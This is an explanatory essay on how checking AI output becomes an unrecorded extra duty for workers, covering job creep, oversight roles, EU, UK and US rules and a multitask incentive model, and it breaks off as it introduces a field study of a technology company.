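# Checking AI output as an added duty: workload, job creep and role design

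## What are human oversight of AI and job creep?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors what an AI system does or produces and can correct it, reject it or stop it. Job creep is the gradual growth of a job as other people come to expect extra tasks that nobody has formally added. Oversight can become one of those tasks. Suppose a housing association's complaints team adopts a tool that drafts replies to tenants. A caseworker who used to write about forty replies a week now checks each draft against the file, looks up the repair dates and the policy that the draft cites, corrects any errors and sends the letter. The weekly target is still forty and the hours are the same. The job description, which predates the tool, lists drafting letters but not checking AI drafts.

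Checking a letter may take the caseworker less time than writing one, or it may take more. This employer can't tell which, because nobody has measured the time. Either way, the job now includes a new task called checking, which means reading an AI output, testing it against facts or standards, and fixing or rejecting it. Checking is the everyday part of oversight, so a caseworker who does it is an overseer, whatever their job title.

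### Gates and switches

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a deliberate and often explicitly assigned activity in which people monitor a system's operation and outputs, and step in when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The caseworker's checking is deliberate, but nobody has assigned it in writing. Faas and colleagues also note that people typically do oversight alongside other work and over long periods. Both conditions favor job creep.

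A person can oversee an AI system from two basic positions. They are "in the loop" if the process cannot produce its result without them, and "on the loop" if the process runs by itself but they can prevent, change or override the result. These definitions come from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* by Baum and Laux (2026), who compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Faas and colleagues use the same taxonomy in their study of eight university tutors overseeing an AI learning assistant, but Kevin Baum is an author of both papers, so this is not independent support for it.

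Requiring a person's approval differs from allowing a veto in what happens when the person does nothing. A computer that needs approval does not act, while one that gives someone a short time to veto goes ahead. An older and influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, treating the difference as a small increase in the machine's authority. Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind.

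Our caseworker is a gate because the letter cannot go out without their sign-off, even if that sign-off has become pure routine. If the association let the tool send replies unaided and asked the caseworker to review the log every Friday, the caseworker would be on the loop. Baum and Laux call that asynchronous oversight, since corrections can improve only later letters, not those already sent. Synchronous oversight means watching in real time with the power to intervene. In anticipatory oversight, someone sets limits beforehand, such as no offers of compensation, and revises them based on how the system behaves.

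Most of the checking that AI adds to existing jobs probably happens in the loop. This is an inference from how the tools work, since a program that drafts letters, notes or reports leaves its output on the user's screen until they act on it. In the loop, the work grows with the number of outputs, and a visible backlog builds up if the user stops reading. On the loop, a skipped review delays nothing, so the work is easier to neglect and easier for a manager to forget. Faas and colleagues expect after-the-fact review of large volumes of AI interactions to become more common as systems act more autonomously, so some people who now approve each output may end up reviewing logs instead.

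Baum and Laux use the term "human oversight" more strictly than most people do. In their sense, an overseer stands outside the process, has had systematic preparation for the role, and can consciously monitor and intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. Someone in the loop who clicks "approve" on every draft without judging it is rubber-stamping, which doesn't count as oversight. Everyday usage is looser and includes the caseworker's reading of drafts, but the strict definition is useful because it depends on whether the person can do the job.

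The caseworker is also in an awkward position, using the tool to produce the reply while supervising that same tool. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, and that often nobody else is available, but they expect conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Overseers can also gradually lose their independent judgment. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician overseeing a warning system in intensive care, whose own sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the system's predictions. A check is most useful when the checker could have reached a different judgment independently. As one remedy, they propose that someone at another level of the organisation review the overall pattern of decisions. That seems sensible, though it gives a second person checking to do.

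### How a favour becomes a duty

Organisational psychologists separate in-role work, which the employer formally requires, from extra-role work, which people do at their own discretion. They call much of the extra-role work organisational citizenship behaviour. *The Costs of Exhibiting Organizational Citizenship Behavior in Customer Service Work* (Deery, Rayton and colleagues, 2017) lists five kinds that researchers commonly recognise: helping colleagues, doing more than the minimum in one's own tasks (conscientiousness), taking part in the life of the organisation, preventing problems with others, and tolerating inconvenience without complaint. The line between in-role and extra-role work is not sharp. Supervisors and their subordinates often disagree about where it is, and supervisors tend to define the job more broadly.

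Job creep, as Linn Van Dyne and Jennifer Ellis describe it in a 2004 book chapter, happens when that line moves. A worker might stay late one evening to proofread a colleague's report, then do it again the next month and the month after. Eventually the manager stops seeing a favour and starts planning around it, and a worker who goes home on time has let somebody down, even though no one decided to change the job. Spik (2018), in *Good Soldiers in Organizations*, quotes a definition from later work that Van Dyne co-wrote, the "slow and subtle expansion of duties", and emphasises that employers come to expect what people do regularly. A worker who still wants to stand out must then find something further to do.

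Van Dyne and Ellis explained the resentment that follows with reactance, an idea from social psychology. People who believe they are free to decide whether, how and when to do something react badly when that freedom is removed or threatened. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* describes reactance as an unpleasant state that pushes people to regain the freedom, even when resisting brings them no benefit. Workers therefore resent the loss of choice as well as the extra hours. A half-hour of proofreading that felt generous in March can feel like an imposition in September because the worker can no longer decline it.

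Colleagues may also resent a person who does too much. *Employee, Manage Thyself* (Bolino, Valcea and Harvey, 2010) reports Van Dyne and Ellis's observation that peers sometimes retaliate, with anything from mild criticism to sabotage of that person's work. A likely motive is that one volunteer can raise what management expects from everybody.

The theory fits AI checking imperfectly, because it assumes that the extra work begins as a favour, and the caseworker's checking came with the tool. *An empirical examination of compulsory extra-role behavior in the workplace* (Vigoda-Gadot, 2007) describes a closer match, in which managers pressure employees into supposedly voluntary work. Checking does sometimes begin as a favour, though. Someone who is good at spotting the tool's mistakes looks over a few drafts for colleagues, and within a few months is routinely checking everyone's. In either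 case, the employer ends up relying on work that it never formally added to anyone's job.

### What extra-role work costs

Few studies have tested job creep directly. In one, *Extra-role behaviors and job creep*, voluntary extra work by service workers in Istanbul was associated with positive emotions and stronger identification with the organisation, while extra work done under pressure was associated with negative emotions and withdrawal. These associations don't establish cause, because unhappy workers may be more likely to describe their extra work as forced. The pattern is still what one would expect from Van Dyne and Ellis's account.

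There is much more research on extra-role work in general. Deery and colleagues studied a British bank's telephone contact centre. In November 2009 supervisors rated how far each employee went beyond the job. The researchers took job performance from company records for January to March 2010, and a year after the ratings they asked employees about emotional exhaustion and work-family conflict. They had expected the time-consuming kinds of extra effort, helping colleagues and conscientiousness, to be linked to more exhaustion and conflict than the other kinds. Only conscientiousness was, and the link was stronger for conscientious people who also performed their formal duties well.

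Conscientiousness is the closest of the five to careful checking, so the result is suggestive here, but it is fragile. Supervisors' ratings and employee details were available for 396 people, but only 79 had complete data at the end. The questions about conscientiousness also included such things as attendance above the norm, which is quite different from reading drafts. In *Are you exhibiting organisational citizenship behaviour?* (World Economic Forum, 2017), written for general readers, the researchers explained that managers tend to delegate more to conscientious employees, who are likely to try to keep their output high. This mechanism is plausible, and worrying for anyone who checks AI output well. However, the study's main measures covered effort, performance and strain, not who handed work to whom.

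Spik also reports that Bolino and Turnley (2005) linked individual initiative with overload, stress and work-family conflict, especially among women. Bergeron and colleagues (2013) studied professional services where rewards depended on results. They found that extra-role work took time away from core tasks and was associated with smaller raises and fewer promotions. The caseworker is in a similar position, because the association counts letters sent but not errors caught before sending. According to Spik, Vigoda-Gadot's research linked compulsory extra work to stress, burnout, thoughts of quitting, lower job satisfaction and less innovation.

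Doing more than a job requires can also benefit workers. In-Mind's *Going the extra mile at work*, a review for general readers, cites studies in which people who did so received better appraisals, felt better that day and found their work more meaningful. A replication across 23 laboratories also found only a small effect for one popular explanation of the drawbacks, that effort uses up a limited store of self-control, though extra work still takes time from other tasks. Whether people choose the extra work seems to explain much of the difference between the good and bad findings. A 2019 study in the same review found that helping lifted people's mood when they had chosen to help, but not when the reason came from outside. None of this research concerned AI, but by analogy, checking AI drafts is less likely to benefit workers who cannot refuse it.

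### Job creep and its neighbours

Writers on AI at work often confuse job creep with three other problems. Job creep concerns how a duty became part of the job. Work intensification, one of the three, means more effort or more tasks in the same working time. Some call it workload creep when it happens gradually. An employer can intensify work openly, for example by announcing that the caseworker's target will rise from forty letters to sixty. A job can also creep without intensifying, if checking the AI's drafts takes less effort than writing the letters did.

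Role overload is having more duties than the time and resources of the job allow. Someone can be badly overloaded even if their job description is accurate. *Compulsory citizenship behavior, role overload, creativity and service-oriented voluntary behavior* (Suhail, Ul Haq and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes extra work imposed by managers from the feeling of overload, and examines whether that feeling explains the work's effect on creativity and other voluntary effort.

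Role ambiguity means not knowing what one is responsible for or by what standard others will judge the work. The caseworker may not know whether to verify every date in a draft or just read it for sense and tone, or whether a wrong date that reaches a tenant is their mistake or the supplier's. Role ambiguity and job creep often occur together. *Working Under the Gun*, a theoretical analysis of jobs during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes employers who still expected people to do loosely defined tasks but gave them no time or resources to do so.

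Distinguishing job creep, ambiguity and overload matters because each needs a different remedy. Adding "checks AI drafts" to the job description ends the creep, in that the duty becomes official. A sentence on what to check, and how thoroughly, would resolve much of the ambiguity. Neither change gives the caseworker more time, so an employer could make both and leave the overload unchanged.

### The *Occupational Medicine* editorial

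*Human-AI interaction is the new frontier of occupational health*, a short piece published in *Occupational Medicine* in January 2026, addresses this workload by name. Lara Shemtob, a clinical research fellow at Imperial College London, wrote it with Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, and Kaveh Asanati. Their central recommendation, as Management-Issues reported it in *Human-AI interaction* (2026), is that the demand of supervising AI should be "quantified, acknowledged and built into roles as they evolve". They warn that hidden workloads could otherwise cancel the benefit of handing tasks to a machine.

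According to the editorial, people who now work independently may find themselves managing several AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy and return the results for review. Instead of doing the task, the person takes on what the editorial calls stewardship, which means briefing the system, monitoring it and refining its output while remaining accountable for the outcome. The British Safety Council's *AI is changing what is expected of humans at work* quotes the authors' view that this shift "requires supervisory skills", which a good caseworker may never have needed. The editorial also predicts that as systems grow more autonomous, fabricated information will become harder to spot and roles more ambiguous. Shemtob, in *Working Well with AI* (2026), a post about the editorial, adds that role ambiguity causes work to be missed and contributes to stress.

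Their recommendation fits the housing association's problems fairly well. Quantifying the demand would let the employer see whether the caseworker is overloaded. Acknowledging it would end the creep. Building it into the role is the step that costs money, because it ought to mean changing the target or the hours.

The piece is an argued opinion without new data. Shemtob calls it an "editorial", though several outlets presented it as research and Management-Issues called it a "study". Its notion of stewardship comes from earlier work by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University on how thinking changes when people use AI, including a shift of effort from gathering information to verifying it. That finding makes a hidden workload plausible but does not show how large it is. Sarkar's employer sells AI tools to workplaces. A warning that such tools create unpaid work is unlikely to help sell them,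 but the stewardship idea may suit a vendor better, since it leaves the user answerable for the quality of the output.

*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of the literature on AI at work, notes that researchers have done little to assess the hazards workers may face, and even less to examine systematically how employers could control them.

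## What do the rules require of employers?

Shemtob and her co-authors want employers to measure the work of supervising AI and make it part of people's roles. None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires this. Lawmakers have mostly worried about whether a person can understand a system and overrule it, so the rules tend to provide for training and authority. They refer only vaguely, if at all, to time for the work and don't mention extra pay.

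| Rule | Time | Training | Authority | Extra pay | Protection from reprisal or blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (high-risk systems) | Only if "support" includes it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (all systems) | No | Yes, to no set level | No | No | No |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | "Sufficient human resources" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, from dismissal and discipline |
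| GDPR, Article 22, and its UK successor | By implication | By implication | Yes, through regulators' guidance | No | No |
| US state laws and bills on human review | Not usually | Not usually | In some | No | In some, from liability |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Most employers are deployers. The main rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, these include systems used in employment, education, access to essential services and law enforcement. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that drafts replies to complaints probably isn't. Our housing association's caseworker would therefore probably fall outside these rules even if the association were in the EU.

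Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, because a reviewer who knows about the bias can still have too many files to resist it.

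Article 14 specifies how many people must check an AI system's output in one situation, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. There is no minimum time for either check.

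Article 26(2) sets out the employer's own duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Of these terms, only "support" could cover time. That reading is plausible, because oversight requires time to examine outputs, but the article doesn't define the word.

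Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. But deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions for a recruitment tool required reviewers to compare every rejected application with the original CV, the employer would have to give them time to do so. The provider's instructions could therefore affect a checker's workload more than the Act itself does.

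Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system that will affect those workers. A manager who must check the system's rankings of other people has no equivalent right to be told about this new task.

In practice, firms may do less than Article 26 requires. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams asked about oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. This is a practitioner's observation, unsupported by survey figures. A chart can show who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has had any training or has time for the work.

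Employers can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). These guidelines are not binding and deal only with classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on deployers' obligations, which could settle whether the support employers must give reviewers includes time.

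Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 without changing their wording. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so a private employer could buy an unchanged 2027 recruitment tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 to the people who oversee it.

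Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers every AI system. Its original wording aimed to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among staff. The July amendment requires employers only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. White & Case describe this as a softening that reduces the risk to businesses when an employee falls short.

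The *AI literacy* guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is similarly flexible and requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. It recommends keeping records because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. Article 4 would clearly cover a caseworker in the EU, but an employer might satisfy it with a short course and still expect the usual forty letters that week.

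### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), comes closest to creating an entitlement to time for oversight. It covers companies, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, that organise work through automated systems. Article 10 requires them to provide "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight of decisions that those systems take or support. At least every two years, and with workers' representatives involved, they must also evaluate how such decisions affect the people working through the app. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

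The overseers under the directive are the platform's own reviewers, who might examine a driver's suspension before it takes effect. They must have the competence, training and authority to override the system. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing their job. They need this protection because a reviewer who often sides with drivers slows the process down and may annoy a manager. The AI Act has no equivalent protection. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the Act, but rejecting a lot of outputs doesn't count as reporting a breach.

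"Sufficient" is still a loose standard, and it applies to the platform as a whole. An inspector could compare the number of suspensions with the number of reviewers and decide that the platform has too few reviewers. A reviewer with more cases than they can handle would find the standard harder to use, especially if colleagues in another office had time to spare.

The directive's reach is also narrow. Adams-Prassl points out in *Regulating AI at Work*, a policy brief on algorithmic management (the use of software to direct or evaluate workers), that the directive leaves people in conventional jobs without the same protection. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) add in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that no EU law covers every algorithmic management tool in ordinary employment. They want a proposed Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review. At the end of November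 2026, the responsible commissioner hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December.

Most platform overseers don't have the directive's protection yet either. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, that all but four had missed it. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) wrote in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had laws in place. About half of the others were still debating bills. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so an overseer in a country that hasn't passed one usually can't enforce Article 10 against the platform.

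### Data protection and "meaningful" involvement

Data protection law applies to many more workplaces, because it doesn't depend on a system being high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Adams-Prassl notes that employers can seldom rely on consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse.

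Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives employers a reason to add a human checker. If that person takes a real part in the decision, the article no longer applies. Under the AI Act, by contrast, adding a reviewer does not change a system's classification. An employer might be tempted to appoint someone who approves everything quickly. European data protection authorities addressed this risk in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, which require oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

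Courts have also examined what human reviewers do, whatever their job title. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

Reviewers need time to consider all the relevant data, so the guidelines indirectly require employers to provide it. An employer that gives reviewers too little time risks making unlawful automated decisions. However, the right under Article 22 belongs to the driver or job applicant, so a reviewer with too many cases has no claim under it. The shortage of time may come to light only when someone else challenges a decision.

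In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Under these provisions, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can add detail to this test by regulation.

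The same Act lets organisations automate more decisions than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. People must be able to learn about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act could reduce routine checking, since an employer might automate decisions and ask staff to review only those that people challenge. The remaining work would be less predictable, because it would depend on the number of challenges.

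In guidance on AI that predates the Act, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against it. It also advised organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject outputs. If reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they have genuinely assessed the output, their decisions may count as solely automated. An employer following this advice would at least have records of the checking, though it could learn little from acceptance rates about how long the checking took.

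The EU may change its rules. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and White & Case described these amendments as still under negotiation in summer 2026.

### Human review in US state laws

American lawmakers have mostly legislated sector by sector, and mostly at the state level. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, surveys the laws and bills that keep a human in the loop. Their wording varies widely. Some require "review", others require "meaningful review" or "significant oversight", and some only prohibit businesses from relying solely on AI.

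The simplest laws require only that a person take part. A 2025 Virginia law, for example, bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement". Under Kentucky's public-sector law, whether human review is required depends on the level of risk or how the AI is used. Under some weaker bills, a business doesn't have to disclose that it used AI on a document, such as a healthcare record, if any person reviews it. Khan warns that businesses can then use even a cursory review to avoid disclosure.

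Washington's 2026 law on health benefits requires a physician to examine any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit. This gives patients a qualified reviewer and makes the physicians' workload depend on how many denials the algorithm proposes. If an insurer adopts a stricter algorithm, the same physicians will have more cases to review unless the insurer hires more of them.

Other proposals, which Khan calls "worker-in-command" bills, strengthen the reviewer's position. Many would let workers reject, modify or override an output. One California bill would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Another would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version of that bill also prohibited performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. That clause came closest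 to protecting a checker's time, because each rejected draft leaves less time to meet a target such as the caseworker's forty letters.

Other bills would require the reviewer to gather independent evidence. Under a 2026 California bill, an employer could use an algorithm only to assist in decisions such as hiring or firing, and the human reviewer would have to compile separate evidence about the worker. A Washington bill would similarly require an independent human investigation before a school disciplined a student based on an algorithm's score. Gathering evidence is much more demanding than signing off on a result, and probably much slower. Without a staffing requirement, the bills with the strictest review requirements could also create the most unrecorded work.

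Some lawmakers reserve certain tasks for people, which leaves no AI output to check. Texas prohibits the use of algorithms in denying healthcare benefits, and an Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, including assessments and care plans. Employers still have to pay someone to do this work.

Khan worries most that laws of this kind may co-opt the worker they name. A business could reassure the public that a human is involved while reducing that person's job to watching the automation run. The system might then supplant the worker's judgment, erode their skills and authority, and eventually lower their pay. The worker could also take the blame when the system fails. Khan calls this a "moral crumple zone," a term borrowed from the researcher Madeleine Elish. It would fit someone who signed off on the output with no real chance to find the error.

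Khan thinks the stronger versions of these laws could offer important protections, and unions and labour advocates see the laws as vital protection against job losses. The essay surveys legal texts, so it can show how a law might co-opt workers but not how often this happens. Many of the texts are also recent or still bills. The worry about co-option seems best founded for laws that require "involvement" and let the employer define it.

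### What ordinary employment law adds

An employer that adds checking to an existing job must also follow general employment law. In the UK, changing the terms of a contract normally requires the employee's agreement, but a new task often won't change the terms, because many contracts require people to carry out other reasonable duties and job descriptions often have no contractual force. Employers must give staff a written statement of their main terms, but its entry for the job can be just a title or a brief description of the work, so the caseworker's statement could remain accurate after the AI tool arrives.

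The closest precedent is *Cresswell v Board of Inland Revenue* (1984), in which tax staff objected when their employer computerised work they had done largely by hand. The High Court held that it was still the same job, done in a different way. Employees must adapt to new methods if the employer provides the necessary training, unless the new skills are so esoteric that it would be unreasonable to expect people to acquire them.

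A housing association would probably rely on *Cresswell* if the caseworker objected to checking drafts. The caseworker could answer that supervising a machine's writing is a different job from writing, but that argument looks hard to win when the drafts are letters about repairs. Someone who had to approve the work of several AI agents across a department would have a better argument.

Working-time law limits how many hours checking can add to the week. Checking required by the employer counts as working time, even if the caseworker does it at home. The UK's Working Time Regulations 1998 cap the average week at 48 hours, unless the worker opts out, and provide for rest breaks. Below the cap, workers have no general statutory right to overtime pay. If checking took the caseworker from 37 hours a week to 40, the association would owe no extra pay unless the contract provided for paid overtime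 or average pay fell below the minimum wage.

In the US, the Fair Labor Standards Act entitles covered employees to one and a half times their regular rate for hours beyond 40 a week. Those hours include work that the employer knows about and allows, even if no manager asked for it. An hourly paid clerk who checks AI output after a shift may therefore have a claim to wages for that time.

Many salaried managers, administrators and professionals are exempt from the overtime rule, and physicians usually are. Washington's review requirement could therefore lengthen a doctor's week without any federal right to extra pay. Most private employers in the US can also add duties without the worker's consent, unless a contract or union agreement prevents it.

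Health and safety law comes closest to requiring employers to examine workload. UK employers must assess risks to their employees' health and review the assessment after a significant change. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, includes work-related stress among those risks. Its standards for managing stress cover the demands of the job, workers' control over it, support, relationships, clarity of role and the handling of change. The standard on demands is relevant when an employer adds a checking task but keeps the target at forty letters, and the standard on role is relevant when the employer doesn't explain how thoroughly to check.

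UK employers must also consult safety representatives or employees in good time about the health and safety consequences of new technology. When the technology is a drafting tool, this consultation is a chance to ask how much work the checking will involve. The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety similarly requires employers to assess risks and consult workers. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, links the Platform Work Directive's rules to the 1989 directive. US federal law has no specific standard on work-related stress.

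A risk assessment doesn't entitle employees to time for checking, because the employer may choose another way to control the risk. Suing afterwards is also difficult. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can usually assume that an employee can withstand the normal pressures of the job, unless it knows of a particular problem or vulnerability. An employee who takes on the extra checking without complaint may therefore weaken a later claim, because the employer can say it saw no warning signs.

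### Should the law set staffing levels?

For most kinds of checking, no rule sets how many people or hours an employer must provide for a given number of AI outputs. Outside platform work, overseers have little specific protection if a manager thinks they reject too many outputs. Enforcement is also weak. Adams-Prassl argues that the AI Act, as product safety legislation, fails to give individuals meaningful rights. In his brief, he suggests, among other reforms, that employers could disclose the competence, authority and accountability of the people involved in algorithmic decisions, though he does not list the time those people have.

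There is a reasonable case for letting employers set their own staffing levels for checking. Checking a complaint letter may take two minutes and checking a legal contract two hours, and either figure could change when the supplier updates the model. A fixed staffing ratio would be too generous in some places and dangerously low in others. The European Union softened the duty on AI literacy on the stated grounds that strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The Bundesnetzagentur likewise argues that no single solution fits such varied needs. Employers might also all adopt the legal minimum, and adding a second reviewer may help little if both are hurried.

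Lawmakers have capped checking work where the task is uniform and errors are serious. Under US federal rules, a person who screens human cells for signs of cancer may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. A similar cap might suit some AI checking, such as reading one type of medical scan, but it is hard to see how anyone could write one for general office work.

The argument for discretion is much weaker against a duty to estimate the hours, record them and discuss them with the people who check. Employers would still choose the number of hours, but they would have to know it. Phillips (2026), in *Why a Human in the Loop Just isn't Good Enough*, urges employers to give reviewers time to look and permission to disagree. He is a barrister whose company provides employment-law guidance and training, so he has some interest in recommending more training. He also concedes that a trained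 reviewer may still approve a biased recommendation, because disagreeing means paperwork and meetings.

Consulting workers need not reduce productivity. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality, though three firms are too few to settle the question.

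## Why does checking get added to jobs without being recorded?

The law mostly leaves staffing to employers, so the time allowed for checking depends on what employers notice. A few ordinary management decisions can make checking very hard to notice, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

### From a sign-off rule to a bigger job

Suppose the housing association requires a member of staff to approve every letter the AI tool drafts. To recruit a reviewer, it would have to write a business case and find money for a salary. Giving the task to the caseworker takes one email and looks free because the association already pays for the caseworker's hours. The caseworker also knows the tenants and the repair files, so the choice makes sense on quality as well as cost.

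If a letter used to take 30 minutes to write and the tool drafts one in a minute, a manager can multiply the 29 minutes saved by forty letters a week and report a saving of about 19 hours. The checking is harder to add up because the caseworker does it in pieces of five or ten minutes between phone calls, and the timesheet has a single code for correspondence. If fifty staff each spent two hours a week checking, the total would be 100 hours, or nearly three full-time posts, but each team leader would see only a few people running slightly late.

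According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, companies can count AI licences, prompts and hours saved, but the work of correcting outputs and supplying missing context has no budget, workflow or owner. Glean sells AI tools that draw on a company's own documents, so it has a reason to emphasise the extra work other tools create. Employers can still test the claim by seeing whether their timesheets have a code for checking AI output.

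Once the saving is reported, the target tends to rise. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*, 46% of those using AI said their employers expected them to handle more after they started, about nine times the 5% who said expectations had fallen. Hubstaff did not weight the answers to match the workforce, and the poll can't show that AI caused the change.

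Suppose the association raises its target from forty letters to fifty, and the caseworker meets it by checking drafts over lunch. The manager sees that the target was met and has no reason to ask how, so next year's plan keeps the target at fifty. This is job creep, although it began with a policy rather than a favour.

### Why unmeasured work loses out

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why measuring one part of a job can damage the rest. In their multitask model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot observe the effort, only imperfect measures of the results, and can tie pay to each measure.

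In a simple version with two tasks, the caseworker spends *t*₁ hours getting letters out and *t*₂ hours checking them. The rewards per hour are *a*₁ and *a*₂, and *C* is the personal cost of working, which depends on the total hours. The caseworker chooses the hours that maximise:

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Moving an hour from checking to sending letters changes the worker's reward by *a*₁ − *a*₂ but leaves their total hours, and so their effort, unchanged. If the association has no measure of checking, *a*₂ is zero, and any reward for letters makes the move worthwhile. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer cannot see how someone divides their time, two tasks must pay the same for an extra hour or the worse-paid one will get no time.

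In an example with invented numbers, the caseworker has 20 hours a week for letters and spends 30 minutes on each, including 20 minutes of checking, so he or she sends 40. The association introduces a bonus of £2 a letter, and the caseworker halves the checking time. Each letter now takes 20 minutes, so the caseworker sends 60 and earns £40 more in bonus than 40 letters would have brought. The 20 extra letters are worth £100 to the association, but the hurried checking misses one more serious error in every 20 letters, which makes three more errors a week at £100 each. The faster checking therefore leaves the association £240 a week worse off, including the extra bonus, while it records a 50% rise in output.

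A larger bonus would make this worse. In the model, an employer may do better by paying a flat salary, because people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will have no reason to neglect the unmeasured part.

Few caseworkers earn a bonus per letter, but a target that affects appraisals or job security can have much the same effect. Deloitte reports that many organisations now also consider AI adoption in promotions, performance reviews and pay, and warns that workers may do just enough to register as active users. An employer that counts both logins and letters encourages caseworkers to use the tool but gives them no reason to read its drafts slowly.

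The model leaves out pride and the fear of blame. A caseworker who would be mortified to send a tenant the wrong date may check every draft anyway and finish at seven in the evening. Quality then holds up because the worker puts in extra hours. Holmström and Milgrom also assumed an employer who knows that both tasks matter and designs the pay accordingly, whereas the housing association may never have thought of checking as a task.

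Some evidence from software fits the prediction. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper on open-source developers. AI can lead them to spend more time writing code and less on project management, which includes reviewing other people's contributions. However, many open-source developers are volunteers without output targets, so rewards may not explain the shift. Manuel Hoffmann, who co-wrote the paper, suggests that people have less need to interact when they can do the work alone, which he says is "not necessarily a bad thing".

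### Eight months inside a technology company

The most detailed account of how AI adds work comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, who studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, the fieldwork took place on site two days a week. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the university, that she watched people work, attended meetings and carried out more than 40 interviews. She asked people to describe their workflows and what they now attempted that they wouldn't have tried before. She and Ranganathan had not set out to test whether AI increases work.

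Ranganathan and Ye studied a company that paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees still worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked for more of the day. The researchers call this intensification, and they found three forms of it.

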